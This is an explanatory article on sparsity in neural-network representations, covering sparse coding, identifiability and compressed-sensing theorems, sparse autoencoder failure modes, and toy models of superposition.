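# Sparsity in the Representations Learned by Deep Networks, and Its Link to Human Concepts

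## What it means for a learned representation to be sparse

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Training sets the layers' rules by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are right. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, which is that layer's representation of the input.

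A representation is sparse if it describes each input with a few active parts out of the many available. English works this way. A sentence uses ten or twenty of the tens of thousands of words in a dictionary, and the next sentence uses a different ten or twenty. If a network represents inputs like this and each part has a meaning, a person could hope to tell what the network is computing from which parts are active. That hope is much weaker if every part is active for every input.

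### Neurons, vectors and features

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. In the simplest networks, each number comes from one hidden unit, or neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The usual textbook function is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with exactly zero.

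A list of two numbers can be treated as an arrow in a plane, and a list of 4,000 numbers as an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Writing an arrow as numbers requires a set of axes, called a basis. The neuron basis gives each neuron its own axis, but another basis would describe the same arrow just as completely, with different numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of an elephant in a photograph. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the feature. The direction may lie along a single neuron's axis or involve thousands of neurons.

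The features in the network are distinct from the latent variables, which are the hidden factors in the world. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, picture the latent variables of an image as a very long list of zeros and ones, in which a one at position 42 might mean that an elephant is present. Nearly all the entries are zero because any one image shows only a few of the objects that exist. This is probably the best reason to expect sparse representations, but it is a fact about images, and a network could still spread those few ones across all its neurons.

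Most language models are transformers, which have two kinds of activation vector that need separate treatment. The first is the residual stream, a vector the model keeps for each token position, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back. Attention blocks move information between positions, while MLP blocks process each position separately. The second kind of vector is inside the MLP blocks, where a weight matrix turns the residual-stream vector into a much longer one. A nonlinearity is then applied to each entry, and a second matrix returns the result to the original size.

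The entries of that long middle vector are the transformer's neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense, for a unit of the MLP's intermediate layer whose activation is read after the nonlinearity. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The residual stream's own coordinates are not neurons in this sense, since no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time.

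### Four properties with one name

Four different properties go by the name of sparsity, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Activation sparsity means that only a small share of neurons is active, or matters, on any one input. In neuroscience, Rolls and Tovee (1995) distinguished sparse codes from local codes, in which a single "grandmother cell" represents one object, and from fully distributed codes, in which all the neurons help represent every object. In a sparse code, a small group of neurons is active for each object, and the groups can overlap. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger language models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, so whether larger models count as sparser depends on whether one measures the share or the number.

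Dictionary sparsity concerns a description that a researcher adds afterwards. The researcher looks for a list of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation vector is close to a sum of just a few of them. The standard tool for finding a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries. A dictionary usually has more directions than the vector has entries, because the extra directions can make the description sparser. For example, suppose a two-neuron layer produces one of three arrows, each at 120 degrees to the other two. With two axes at right angles, at most one arrow can lie along an axis, and the others need two numbers each. A dictionary of three directions describes every arrow with one active entry. However, giving each input its own dictionary entry would also make the description perfectly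 sparse while explaining nothing, so a dictionary has to be judged by more than its sparsity.

A layer is weight-sparse if most of its weights are zero. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 numbers to 4,000 neurons has four million weights, and a weight-sparse version sets most of them to zero. The same weights are zero for every input, whereas the set of active neurons changes from one input to the next. Even if each neuron has only one incoming weight, all the neurons may be active all the time. Circuit sparsity is a related property of circuits, which are sets of connected network parts that together produce a given behaviour. A circuit is sparse if a few parts and connections suffice for that behaviour.

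The fourth property, sparsity of interactions, depends only on how a model's output varies with its input, so a model with every neuron active could still have it. Consider a model that scores a ten-word film review. The ten words form 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one, and in principle each subset could have its own effect on the score, beyond the effects of its smaller parts. Interactions are sparse if only a handful of subsets have such an effect. For example, "not" and "good" might have one together, while most other pairs and triples do not.

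The gap between these properties causes problems in practice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that the features an SAE finds in an MLP layer are typically combinations of extremely many neurons. A description with few active dictionary entries can therefore be very dense when traced through the neurons that do the computing. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing circuits.

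### Measuring it

The simplest measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero entries in a vector. L0 ignores the size of those entries, so the vector (1, 0.001) has an L0 of 2, the same as (1, 1). It is well defined for ReLU neurons, which produce true zeros. But many current language models use smoother functions, and the activations Tigges and colleagues study take both positive and negative values and are seldom exactly zero, so L0 would count almost every neuron as active. An alternative is to set the weakest activations to zero and see how much worse the model's predictions get, which measures how many neurons matter to those predictions.

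The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. It changes gradually as the entries change, which makes it convenient in training, but it also depends on the vector's overall scale. Halving every activation halves the L1 norm without changing the pattern of activity, so the norm can meaningfully compare sparsity only between vectors of equal Euclidean length.

Graded measures add up a value for each entry that rises with the entry's size but grows more slowly once the entry is large, so one large entry adds less to the total than several medium ones. In an early example, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field, two vision scientists at Cornell University, used the sum of log(1 + x²) over the entries x, among other choices. The table gives all three measures for two vectors of length 1.

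| Measure | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of log(1 + x²) | 0.69 | 0.81 |

All three measures rank the left-hand vector as sparser. The logarithmic measure is sensitive to scale in a less obvious way than L1. When the entries are tiny, log(1 + x²) is nearly equal to x², and the sum of squares depends only on the vector's length, so the measure barely distinguishes a sparse vector from a spread-out one. The two vectors have values of 4.6 and 7.9 at length 10, but their values differ by less than a third of one percent at length 0.1. Olshausen and Field therefore first divide each entry by a scaling constant.

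### The same vector in another basis

Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives the other vector in the table, (0.71, 0.71). Keeping the vector fixed and rotating the axes by 45 degrees in the opposite direction gives the same new coordinates. In that case L0 rises from 1 to 2, although the vector and the information it carries stay the same.

In high dimensions, rotating the basis can drastically change how sparse a vector is. If a vector has 1,000 entries, one equal to 1 and the rest 0, then writing it in a randomly rotated basis raises its L0 from 1 to 1,000 and its L1 from 1 to about 25. Conversely, choosing a basis with one axis along a vector makes that vector perfectly sparse. So a claim that a representation is sparse is meaningful only if it is about many inputs in the same specified basis or dictionary.

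In a purely linear network, the choice of basis for a layer's activations is arbitrary. Rotating the activation vectors and building the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each entry separately, breaks this freedom. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither entry is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so rotating a ReLU layer changes what the network does. In general, the only changes still allowed are reordering the neurons, or scaling one up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor. The neuron basis is therefore privileged, meaning that the network's arithmetic treats its axes differently from all others. This makes having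 few active neurons a property of the network, and not just of the coordinates chosen to describe it.

The architecture does not favor any particular coordinates in the residual stream. One can rotate the stream and adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior, as the tutorial *mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025) explains. In trained models, however, individual coordinates do carry some significance. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the updates to each dimension separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special. The paper rules out layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic as causes.

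A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) hypothesises that superposition works against this alignment. In superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so the features cannot all align with neurons.

### Where the idea came from

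The case for sparse codes began in neuroscience. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what the relays between the sense organs and the brain are for. One of his three hypotheses was that they recode messages to remove redundancy while losing little information, which under his assumptions amounts to using fewer nerve impulses. In his smallest example, a relay has two input fibres and two output fibres. Each input fibre either fires or stays silent, so there are four possible messages. To save impulses, the relay represents the most common message by silence on both outputs and the rarest by an impulse on both, so any impulse signals a less common message.

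From this, Barlow concluded that activity in very few neurons, perhaps just one, might represent everything a person perceives at a given instant, an idea he himself called monstrous at first sight. He argued that a skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with very few words, at about four per second from a vocabulary of some 10,000. A million cells that together produce one impulse every tenth of a second should do at least as well, and each cell would fire about once a day. A decade later, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he stated the principle in a form that still serves as a definition: as complete a representation of the stimulus as possible, with the fewest active neurons.

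Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew part of his earlier argument. He still thought the brain should keep the number of active neurons low, but no longer thought it should keep the total number low. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has roughly a billion neurons, so the brain is not saving on neurons. A compact code is good for sending messages but poor for learning from them. Ten neurons that are each on or off can label 1,000 different situations, but each neuron is then on for about half of them, and no neuron's activity shows how often any particular situation occurs. In the simpler of two models that Barlow cites, reliable counting of 1,000 situations takes about 1,000 neurons.

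Olshausen and Field turned the economy argument into a working algorithm. They treated each small patch of an image as a weighted sum of learned patterns and minimised a cost with two terms:

cost = (reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of S(aᵢ/σ) over all the weights aᵢ)

Here S is a sparsity penalty such as log(1 + x²), σ is the scaling constant, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. For each patch, the algorithm finds the weights aᵢ that minimise the objective function, and over many patches it slowly adjusts the patterns. In a first test on artificial images with a known sparse structure, it recovered the underlying components. The next test used 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest, with 192 patterns and about 400,000 patch presentations.

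The vast majority of the patterns became small edge detectors, each confined to one place, one orientation and one scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to images in much the same way. The algorithm had no built-in information about edges or brains. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance and has no sparsity term, produces patterns spread over the whole patch, most of which resemble no known cell. The two researchers acknowledged limits to the result, including that it does not account for cells that respond to the direction of motion or for the more nonlinear cells further along the visual pathway. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), their follow-up, studied codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, the arrangement that SAE dictionaries now use.

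### What is in dispute

Olshausen and Field included sparsity in their training objective. Engineers usually train ordinary image classifiers and language models only to make correct predictions, so whether deep networks learn sparse representations anyway is an open question. If they do, the cause must lie in the data, the architecture or the training procedure, and is worth identifying. Even a very sparse code might have parts that match no concept a person would recognise, so the link to human concepts needs separate evidence.

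Researchers also disagree about which basis contains the sparse parts, and this affects the answers to the other questions about sparsity. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most interpretability tools work with learned features or residual-stream directions and few work with neurons, largely because single neurons often fire on unrelated inputs. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread the evidence and that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. Klindt and colleagues locate the parts in overlapping directions that outnumber the neurons and that sparse coding can separate. A third view is that some parts are multi-dimensional structures. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer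 Circuits Thread*, found geometric structure of this general kind behind a counting task. A position on a circle takes two numbers, so counting active directions can make one such structure look like two features.

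## Theorems: when sparse latent variables can be recovered

A network could represent every latent variable behind its inputs without any single neuron standing for one of them. Suppose an image has two latent variables, the amount of elephant z₁ and the amount of ball z₂. One neuron computes z₁ + z₂ and another computes z₁ − z₂. Neither neuron stands for an elephant or a ball, but both variables can be recovered, since half the sum of the two activations is z₁ and half the difference is z₂. The two latent variables have perpendicular directions in the layer, so superposition is not the cause. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, or responsive to several unrelated things.

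Recovering the latent variables is harder when we see only the activations. We can write the activation vector as y = Az, where z is the list of latent variables and each column of A is the direction that one latent variable adds. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, y also equals (AM)(M⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix M. So a different set of directions, with different latent variables, explains the activations just as well. Latent variables are identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions rule out every such alternative except those that only reorder or rescale the variables.

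### Why sparsity breaks the tie

Sparsity helps recover latent variables because it gives the data a distinctive shape. Suppose two latent variables are independent and each is zero most of the time. When either is active, usually only one is, so a scatter plot of their values looks like a plus sign. A linear mixture tilts the arms of the plus sign so that they point exactly along the columns of A. An observer who has only the activations can therefore read the directions of the columns off the plot, but cannot determine their order or scale.

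When latent variables are Gaussian, the shape of their distribution does not show which directions correspond to the individual variables. Two independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. If the variances differ, the cloud is an ellipse, but an observer who does not know the units can rescale it into a circle. *DSReg* (2026) cites a proof that one way of training networks without labels identifies Gaussian latent variables only up to a rotation or reflection. It also reviews work in which Gaussian latent variables can be recovered through a different kind of sparsity, where each observed quantity depends on only a few of the latent variables, however many of those are active.

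Klindt and colleagues build a three-step argument on this. First, training on classification makes a network's activations a linear function of the latent variables. Second, sparse coding recovers the variables from this linear mixture. Third, because nobody knows the true latent variables of real photographs, recovery has to be judged by measuring how interpretable the recovered parts are. They illustrate the first step with an image network. Its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball add up to roughly its vector for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match was well above a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels gave no such match (p ≈ 0.88).

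The theorem behind the first step, by Reizinger and colleagues (2024), has two assumptions that fit badly with the second step. It assumes that the latent variables lie on the surface of a sphere, where they are dense, and that there are exactly as many dimensions as latent variables. But sparse coding is most useful when the latent variables outnumber the dimensions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches.

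### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly zero vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions, and three latent variables z₁, z₂ and z₃ have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation vector is then (z₁ + z₃, z₂ + z₃). If it equals (2, 2), there are two equations for three unknowns, and the latent variables could be (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 2) or any of infinitely many others. But if only one latent variable can be active at a time, the only solution is (0, 0, 2).

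The relevant property of the directions is their spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. No two of the three columns here are parallel, so every pair is independent. The first two add up to the third, so all three are dependent and the spark is 3.

A vector is k-sparse if it has at most k nonzero entries. If the spark is greater than 2k, no two different k-sparse vectors give the same measurement. If two did, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and a measurement of zero, so some set of 2k or fewer columns would be dependent. The spark of 3 in the example is enough for k = 1, but k = 2 needs a spark of at least 5. Recovery does fail with two active latent variables, since (3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both give the measurement (3, 1).

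With thousands of latent variables, checking every combination of active ones is infeasible. The standard shortcut, basis pursuit, chooses the explanation with the smallest L1 norm. The three candidates for (2, 2) have L1 norms of 4, 3 and 2, so it chooses the one with norm 2, which is correct. To succeed in general, basis pursuit needs a somewhat stronger condition than a high spark. Theorists often assume the restricted isometry property, which means that the mapping roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector.

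No linear readout could replace this procedure, even in the small example. A linear map that turns (1, 0) into the code (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1, 0) must turn (1, 1) into (1, 1, 0), but the right answer is (0, 0, 1). With suitable directions, sparse decoding of N latent variables with K active at once needs on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that linear decoding needs nearly K² in place of the factor K. This is because a linear readout for one latent variable also picks up a little of every other active one. The more that are active together, the closer to perpendicular the readout's direction has to be to the directions of the other latent variables.

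Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million latent variables, with 100 active, requires about 920 dimensions for sparse decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding. A typical transformer's 4,096 dimensions would be more than enough for sparse decoding but far too few for linear decoding. Both figures are rough because they set unknown constant factors to one. The linear figure also goes beyond what the theorem proves, because for these numbers the lower bound covers only errors above about 2.2, while the features' values lie between −1 and 1.

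All of this assumes that the observer already knows the directions, but an interpretability researcher also has to learn the dictionary from the activations. Classical results guarantee a unique dictionary if the data are sparse enough and contain enough different combinations of active latent variables.

### Zhou and Klindt's two routes to recovery

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) try to fix the mismatch between the first two steps. In their model, an unknown invertible function turns n latent variables into an input, and a network turns the input into m activations. A linear readout of the activations then predicts a label. Their central assumption is that the true labels are log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the odds between any two labels is a weighted sum of the latent variables. The number of independent combinations of latent variables that affect the labels,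 written n′, matters more than n.

They consider two accounts of where labels come from. In the generative account, the label comes first, as when a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. Given the label, each latent variable follows an exponential distribution, which yields small positive values often and large ones rarely. Every latent variable then affects the labels, so n′ = n. In the discriminative account, the latent variables come first, as when a person looks at an image and names what is in it. The label may then depend on the latent variables only through a shorter list of measurements Bz, so n′ can be smaller than n.

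**Enough dimensions.** If m is at least n′, every network that reaches the lowest possible loss has activations of the form Az + ν(z). The term ν(z) can be anything because it doesn't affect the readout's output. This follows because a network with enough dimensions can match the true label probabilities exactly, so an optimal one does. Its log-odds between two labels are a weighted sum of its activations, and the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the latent variables. Setting these equal for enough pairs of labels gives linear equations that relate the activations to z.

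**Too few dimensions.** If m is smaller than n′, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. A linear encoder would map a whole line of different latent values to the zero vector, where the network can only predict all labels as equally likely. Zhou and Klindt show that such an encoder could be optimal only if its readout gave all labels equal probability for every input, and a simple alternative performs better than that. The proof assumes that the latent variables fill a solid region of space, so it does not cover exactly sparse ones, which lie on lower-dimensional slices of that region.

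**One latent variable per neuron.** Within the generative account, this result assumes exactly as many neurons as latent variables, non-negative activations, and a fixed activation variance within each label. It also assumes that training yields the optimal network with the smallest mean squared activation, which Zhou and Klindt treat as energy. Each neuron then encodes exactly one latent variable, up to scale.

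An example with two independent exponential latent variables, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 1 and variance 1, shows why. A neuron that computes az₁ + bz₂ with a² + b² = 1 has variance 1 and mean a + b, so its energy is 1 + (a + b)². An unmixed neuron, with weights (1, 0), has an energy of 2, while an evenly mixed one, with weights (0.71, 0.71), has an energy of 3. A neuron with weights (0.71, −0.71) has an energy of only 1, so a rotated pair of neurons would have the same total energy as an unmixed pair, 4. But the non-negativity condition excludes the rotated pair, because the neuron with the negative weight sometimes takes negative values.

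**Sparse recovery.** In the discriminative account, suppose that at most k latent variables are active at once, that B has a spark greater than 2k, and that m is at least n′. The trained network then loses the same information about z as B does. Its matrix A therefore has the same spark, and z is the only k-sparse solution to the equations given by the activations. The theorem covers superposition, since the layer may have fewer neurons than there are latent variables, and every neuron can be a mixture of them.

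The two routes lead to different kinds of sparsity, and neither theorem predicts that few neurons will be active. Under the first, each neuron has a single meaning, but an exponential variable is never exactly zero, so the L0 of the activation vector is as high as it can be. Under the second, a sparse description exists in a dictionary, though every neuron may still be active on every input.

### Tests on synthetic data

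Zhou and Klindt tested the one-per-neuron result on five latent variables and 100 labels, with a small network as the unknown function and ten runs per condition. They scored it with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each neuron with one latent variable and is 1 when every pair matches perfectly. In all conditions, the activations were almost perfectly linear in the latent variables. Individual neurons lined up with single latent variables only when the latent variables were exponentially distributed and the neurons were non-negative, and even then it took a long time.

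They then broke the assumptions one at a time, starting from a version trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and serves as the energy constraint.

| Change to the reference version | MCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between latent variables | 0.968 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential latent variables | 0.668 |
| Latent variables much less predictable under some labels than others | 0.662 |
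| Each latent value made negative with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Each latent value made negative with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |
| Neurons allowed to take negative values | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |

The result holds up much better under some violations of its conditions than others. In the fourth row, adding a constant offset for each label to the readout recovers most of the loss, raising the score to 0.962. Recovery fails when the latent variables are signed, but signed neurons have almost no effect. This is surprising because the proof relies heavily on non-negative activations, and it means that something in the training procedure besides the non-negative output must favour unmixed neurons. Zhou and Klindt caution that their conditions are jointly sufficient, and that these runs show what one training procedure finds, not which conditions are necessary.

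In a test of the capacity threshold, the labels depended on eight combinations of latent variables, and the encoder had between 2 and 10 dimensions. With fewer than eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder always achieved a lower loss than a linear one. With eight or more, both came close to zero loss. The threshold was eight for all three latent distributions tested.

The sparse-recovery experiment used 16 latent variables, with one to three active at a time, represented in eight dimensions. A supervised sparse decoder recovered the latent variables almost perfectly, while a linear decoder explained only about half their variance, as the theory predicts when there are half as many dimensions as latent variables. Learning the dictionary without access to the latent variables, which is harder and more realistic, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active latent variable and did notably worse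 with two or three. The encoder in this test was linear and received the latent variables directly, so the test left out the nonlinear mixing that the theorem allows for.

### Tests on trained networks and macaque cortex

The true latent variables of real systems are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If two systems have both recovered the latent variables of similar data, a neuron with one clear meaning in the first should have a close counterpart in the second. They scored the clarity of each neuron's meaning with an automated interpretability measure, and scored how well the neuron was matched by its strongest correlation with any neuron in the other system.

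Clarity and match were positively related in all 12 directed comparisons among four image networks: VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. The relation was weaker among three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which processed single common words rather than running text. The macaque data came from 58 neurons in one animal and 110 in another, recorded while the animals viewed 3,200 images. The neurons were in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The correlations were 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.31), neither statistically significant.

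This positive correlation is weak support for the theorems because many other explanations also predict it. In the macaque data, for instance, a noisy neuron would tend to score low on both measures regardless of how the brain encodes information. The comparison also does not show whether any of these systems meets the theorems' conditions.

### How far the assumptions reach

The theorems describe networks at the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, and training may stop well short of that. Zhou and Klindt found that even with five latent variables, only 3 of 10 runs without weight decay reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates. All 10 did with the strongest weight decay they tried.

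Exact capacity is an odder requirement, because nothing makes the number of latent variables in the world equal the width of a layer. If there are more latent variables than neurons, they can't each have their own neuron. The case with more neurons than latent variables looks more promising. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the data for each neuron in such a network to encode just one latent variable. The result applies to linear autoencoders with non-negative activations and linearly mixed inputs, a much simpler setting than a deep classifier.

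The network's activations are linear in the latent variables because the log-linear assumption already makes the true log-odds linear in them. Under this assumption, each latent variable shifts the log-odds between two labels by an amount that does not depend on the others. A label such as "exactly one of the two animals is present" violates this assumption. Treating that combination as a separate latent variable would restore it, but the theorem would then apply to whichever variables make the labels log-linear, and those may not be the ones a person would name.

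Sparse recovery also requires that latent variables be exactly zero when inactive and that only a limited number be active at once. If every variable is at least slightly active in a scene, the uniqueness argument doesn't apply directly, and recovery has to rely on approximate versions of it. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their account to be whether a truly sparse process generates real data, and they doubt that data or theory will ever settle the question.

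### From recoverable to recovered

Even if all the assumptions hold and a unique sparse description exists, an algorithm still has to find it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed SAEs and related methods in a setting where activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions. They identified two ways these methods can fail.

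The first is that an SAE can reconstruct every activation vector exactly with the wrong dictionary. For example, suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and take non-negative values. An SAE whose three dictionary entries lie along (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct every activation vector, but none of its entries matches either feature. Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish this dictionary from the true one. A sparsity penalty can, because this dictionary needs two active entries to represent a single feature and the true one needs only one. Tang and colleagues show that this ambiguity in reconstruction is general when the dictionary has more entries than there are features.

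Second, training can get stuck. In Tang and colleagues' smallest example, there are two features at right angles and two dictionary entries, but the second entry is dead, so it never activates. The first responds to both features and rebuilds each as (0.5, 0.5). The loss is 1, although a solution with zero loss exists. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder does not help, because a single working entry cannot get the loss below 1 and the dead entry receives no signal that would revive it. Tang and colleagues call such points spurious partial minima, and prove that one exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among the entries in which some entry has to serve two or more.

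Their proof uses an approximation that becomes accurate when features almost always appear alone, so extreme sparsity does not remove the traps, even though it makes compressed sensing easiest. We can infer little from the proof about how often training falls into a trap. To measure this, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each active about 1% of the time, and dictionaries of 16,000 entries. An SAE that keeps only its k largest activations recovered 84.9% of the features, counting a feature as recovered if its similarity to an entry was above 0.95. An SAE with plain ReLU activations recovered none. Its best matches had an average similarity of 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. Fixing some entries in advance to known features raised the first SAE's recovery rate to 87.6%, measured on the features that were not fixed.

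Barin-Pacela and colleagues traced the failure to the dictionary. On synthetic data with between 50 and 10,000 latent variables, a standard sparse decoder given the true directions had an MCC of at least 0.95. When a classical algorithm also had to learn the directions, the score fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 latent variables. For SAEs, replacing the encoder with the sparse decoder while keeping the learned dictionary made little difference, because many of the learned directions were wrong. With 100 latent variables, increasing the data to 1,000 samples raised the classical algorithm's score from about 0.5 to 0.98, but SAEs did not improve in the same way.

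The true features of a real network are unknown, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proposes a weaker test, which is whether two SAEs trained separately on the same activations agree. If they disagree, at least one has not found the true features, though they can also agree and both be wrong. The paper proves that two SAEs can share every dictionary direction and still assign different active entries to the same input, as with the two explanations of (3, 1) above. Its guarantee of near-agreement requires the dictionary to roughly preserve lengths for the combinations of entries that occur, and it requires varied data, in which no two entries always appear together.

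## Toy models: when small networks store overlapping features

Nobody has a list of a large model's features, so researchers have built toy models, small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used them to study when a network starts to store more features than it has dimensions. Most later work on superposition builds on their answer.

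### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, a network must compress two features into a single number h and then reconstruct both. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The network's loss is the sum of the squared errors on the two features.

The network could keep the first feature and drop the second, always outputting the second one's average, p. The first feature contributes no error, and the second contributes an error of (1 − p)² when it is on and p² when it is off, which averages to p(1 − p).

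Alternatively, the features could share the dimension, with the first stored as +1 and the second as −1. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the network rebuilds the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If at most one feature is on, both outputs are exactly right. If both are on, they cancel, so h and both outputs are 0, for a total error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p².

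Sharing is better when 2p² is less than p(1 − p), which means when p is below 1/3.

| Probability p that a feature is on | Cost of sharing, 2p² | Cost of dropping one, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Sharing a dimension between two features works better than dropping one only because of the ReLU. Without it, the outputs would be (1, −1) when only the first feature is active, and nothing would remove the erroneous −1. Even with the best constant added to each output, the loss would be 2p(1 − p), twice the loss from dropping a feature, and no other linear scheme does better than dropping one.

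Features can also differ in importance. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much as errors on the first, sharing is better only when p is below about 0.083. A less important feature has to be rarer for the benefit of storing it to outweigh the errors it causes in the more important one.

### The experiments of 2022

The main model of Elhage and colleagues is a larger version of this example. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and rebuilds it with the same weights:

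h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In the first experiment, 20 features had to pass through 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network stored only the five most important ones, at right angles to each other. A version without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network began to store extra ones, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions, like the +1 and −1 above. The features began to overlap in order of importance, starting with the least important.

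Elhage and colleagues examined the transition more closely by training networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the chance of a feature being active from 1 down to 0.01. The network either ignored the second feature, gave it the dimension and ignored the first, or stored both in opposite directions along the dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which they called a phase change. The change is abrupt because each arrangement has its own loss curve, as the arithmetic above shows, and the best arrangement switches where two curves cross.

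Splitting the loss by the number of active features shows why sparsity matters so much. When S is close to 1, nearly all inputs have one active feature or none. When one feature is active, the only error is interference, the false signal it sends to the outputs of other features. The ReLU sets negative interference to zero, and a small negative bias can cancel weak positive interference. The error that the network can't remove this way comes mostly from inputs with several active features, which are rare.

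### Pentagons and other shapes

When all features were equally important and equally sparse, their directions formed regular shapes, such as a pentagon for five features in two dimensions. If one feature in the pentagon is active, its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, each receive a false signal of about 0.31, which the bias can suppress. The other two features each receive about −0.81, which the ReLU removes.

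Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors, including its own, onto its direction. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. Two features that point in opposite directions score 1/2 each, and five features arranged in a pentagon score 2/5 each. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/3 for triangles. Arranging the features resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere.

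Unequal features distort these shapes. When one of the five features in a pentagon became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it became rare enough, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four into two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

Correlations between features also affect how the network arranges them. When features occurred together, the network tended to store them at right angles to each other. If there wasn't room for that, it placed them side by side, and with still less room it merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. So even in superposition, the features active on one kind of input may barely overlap, and which features share a direction depends on which ones occur together in the data.

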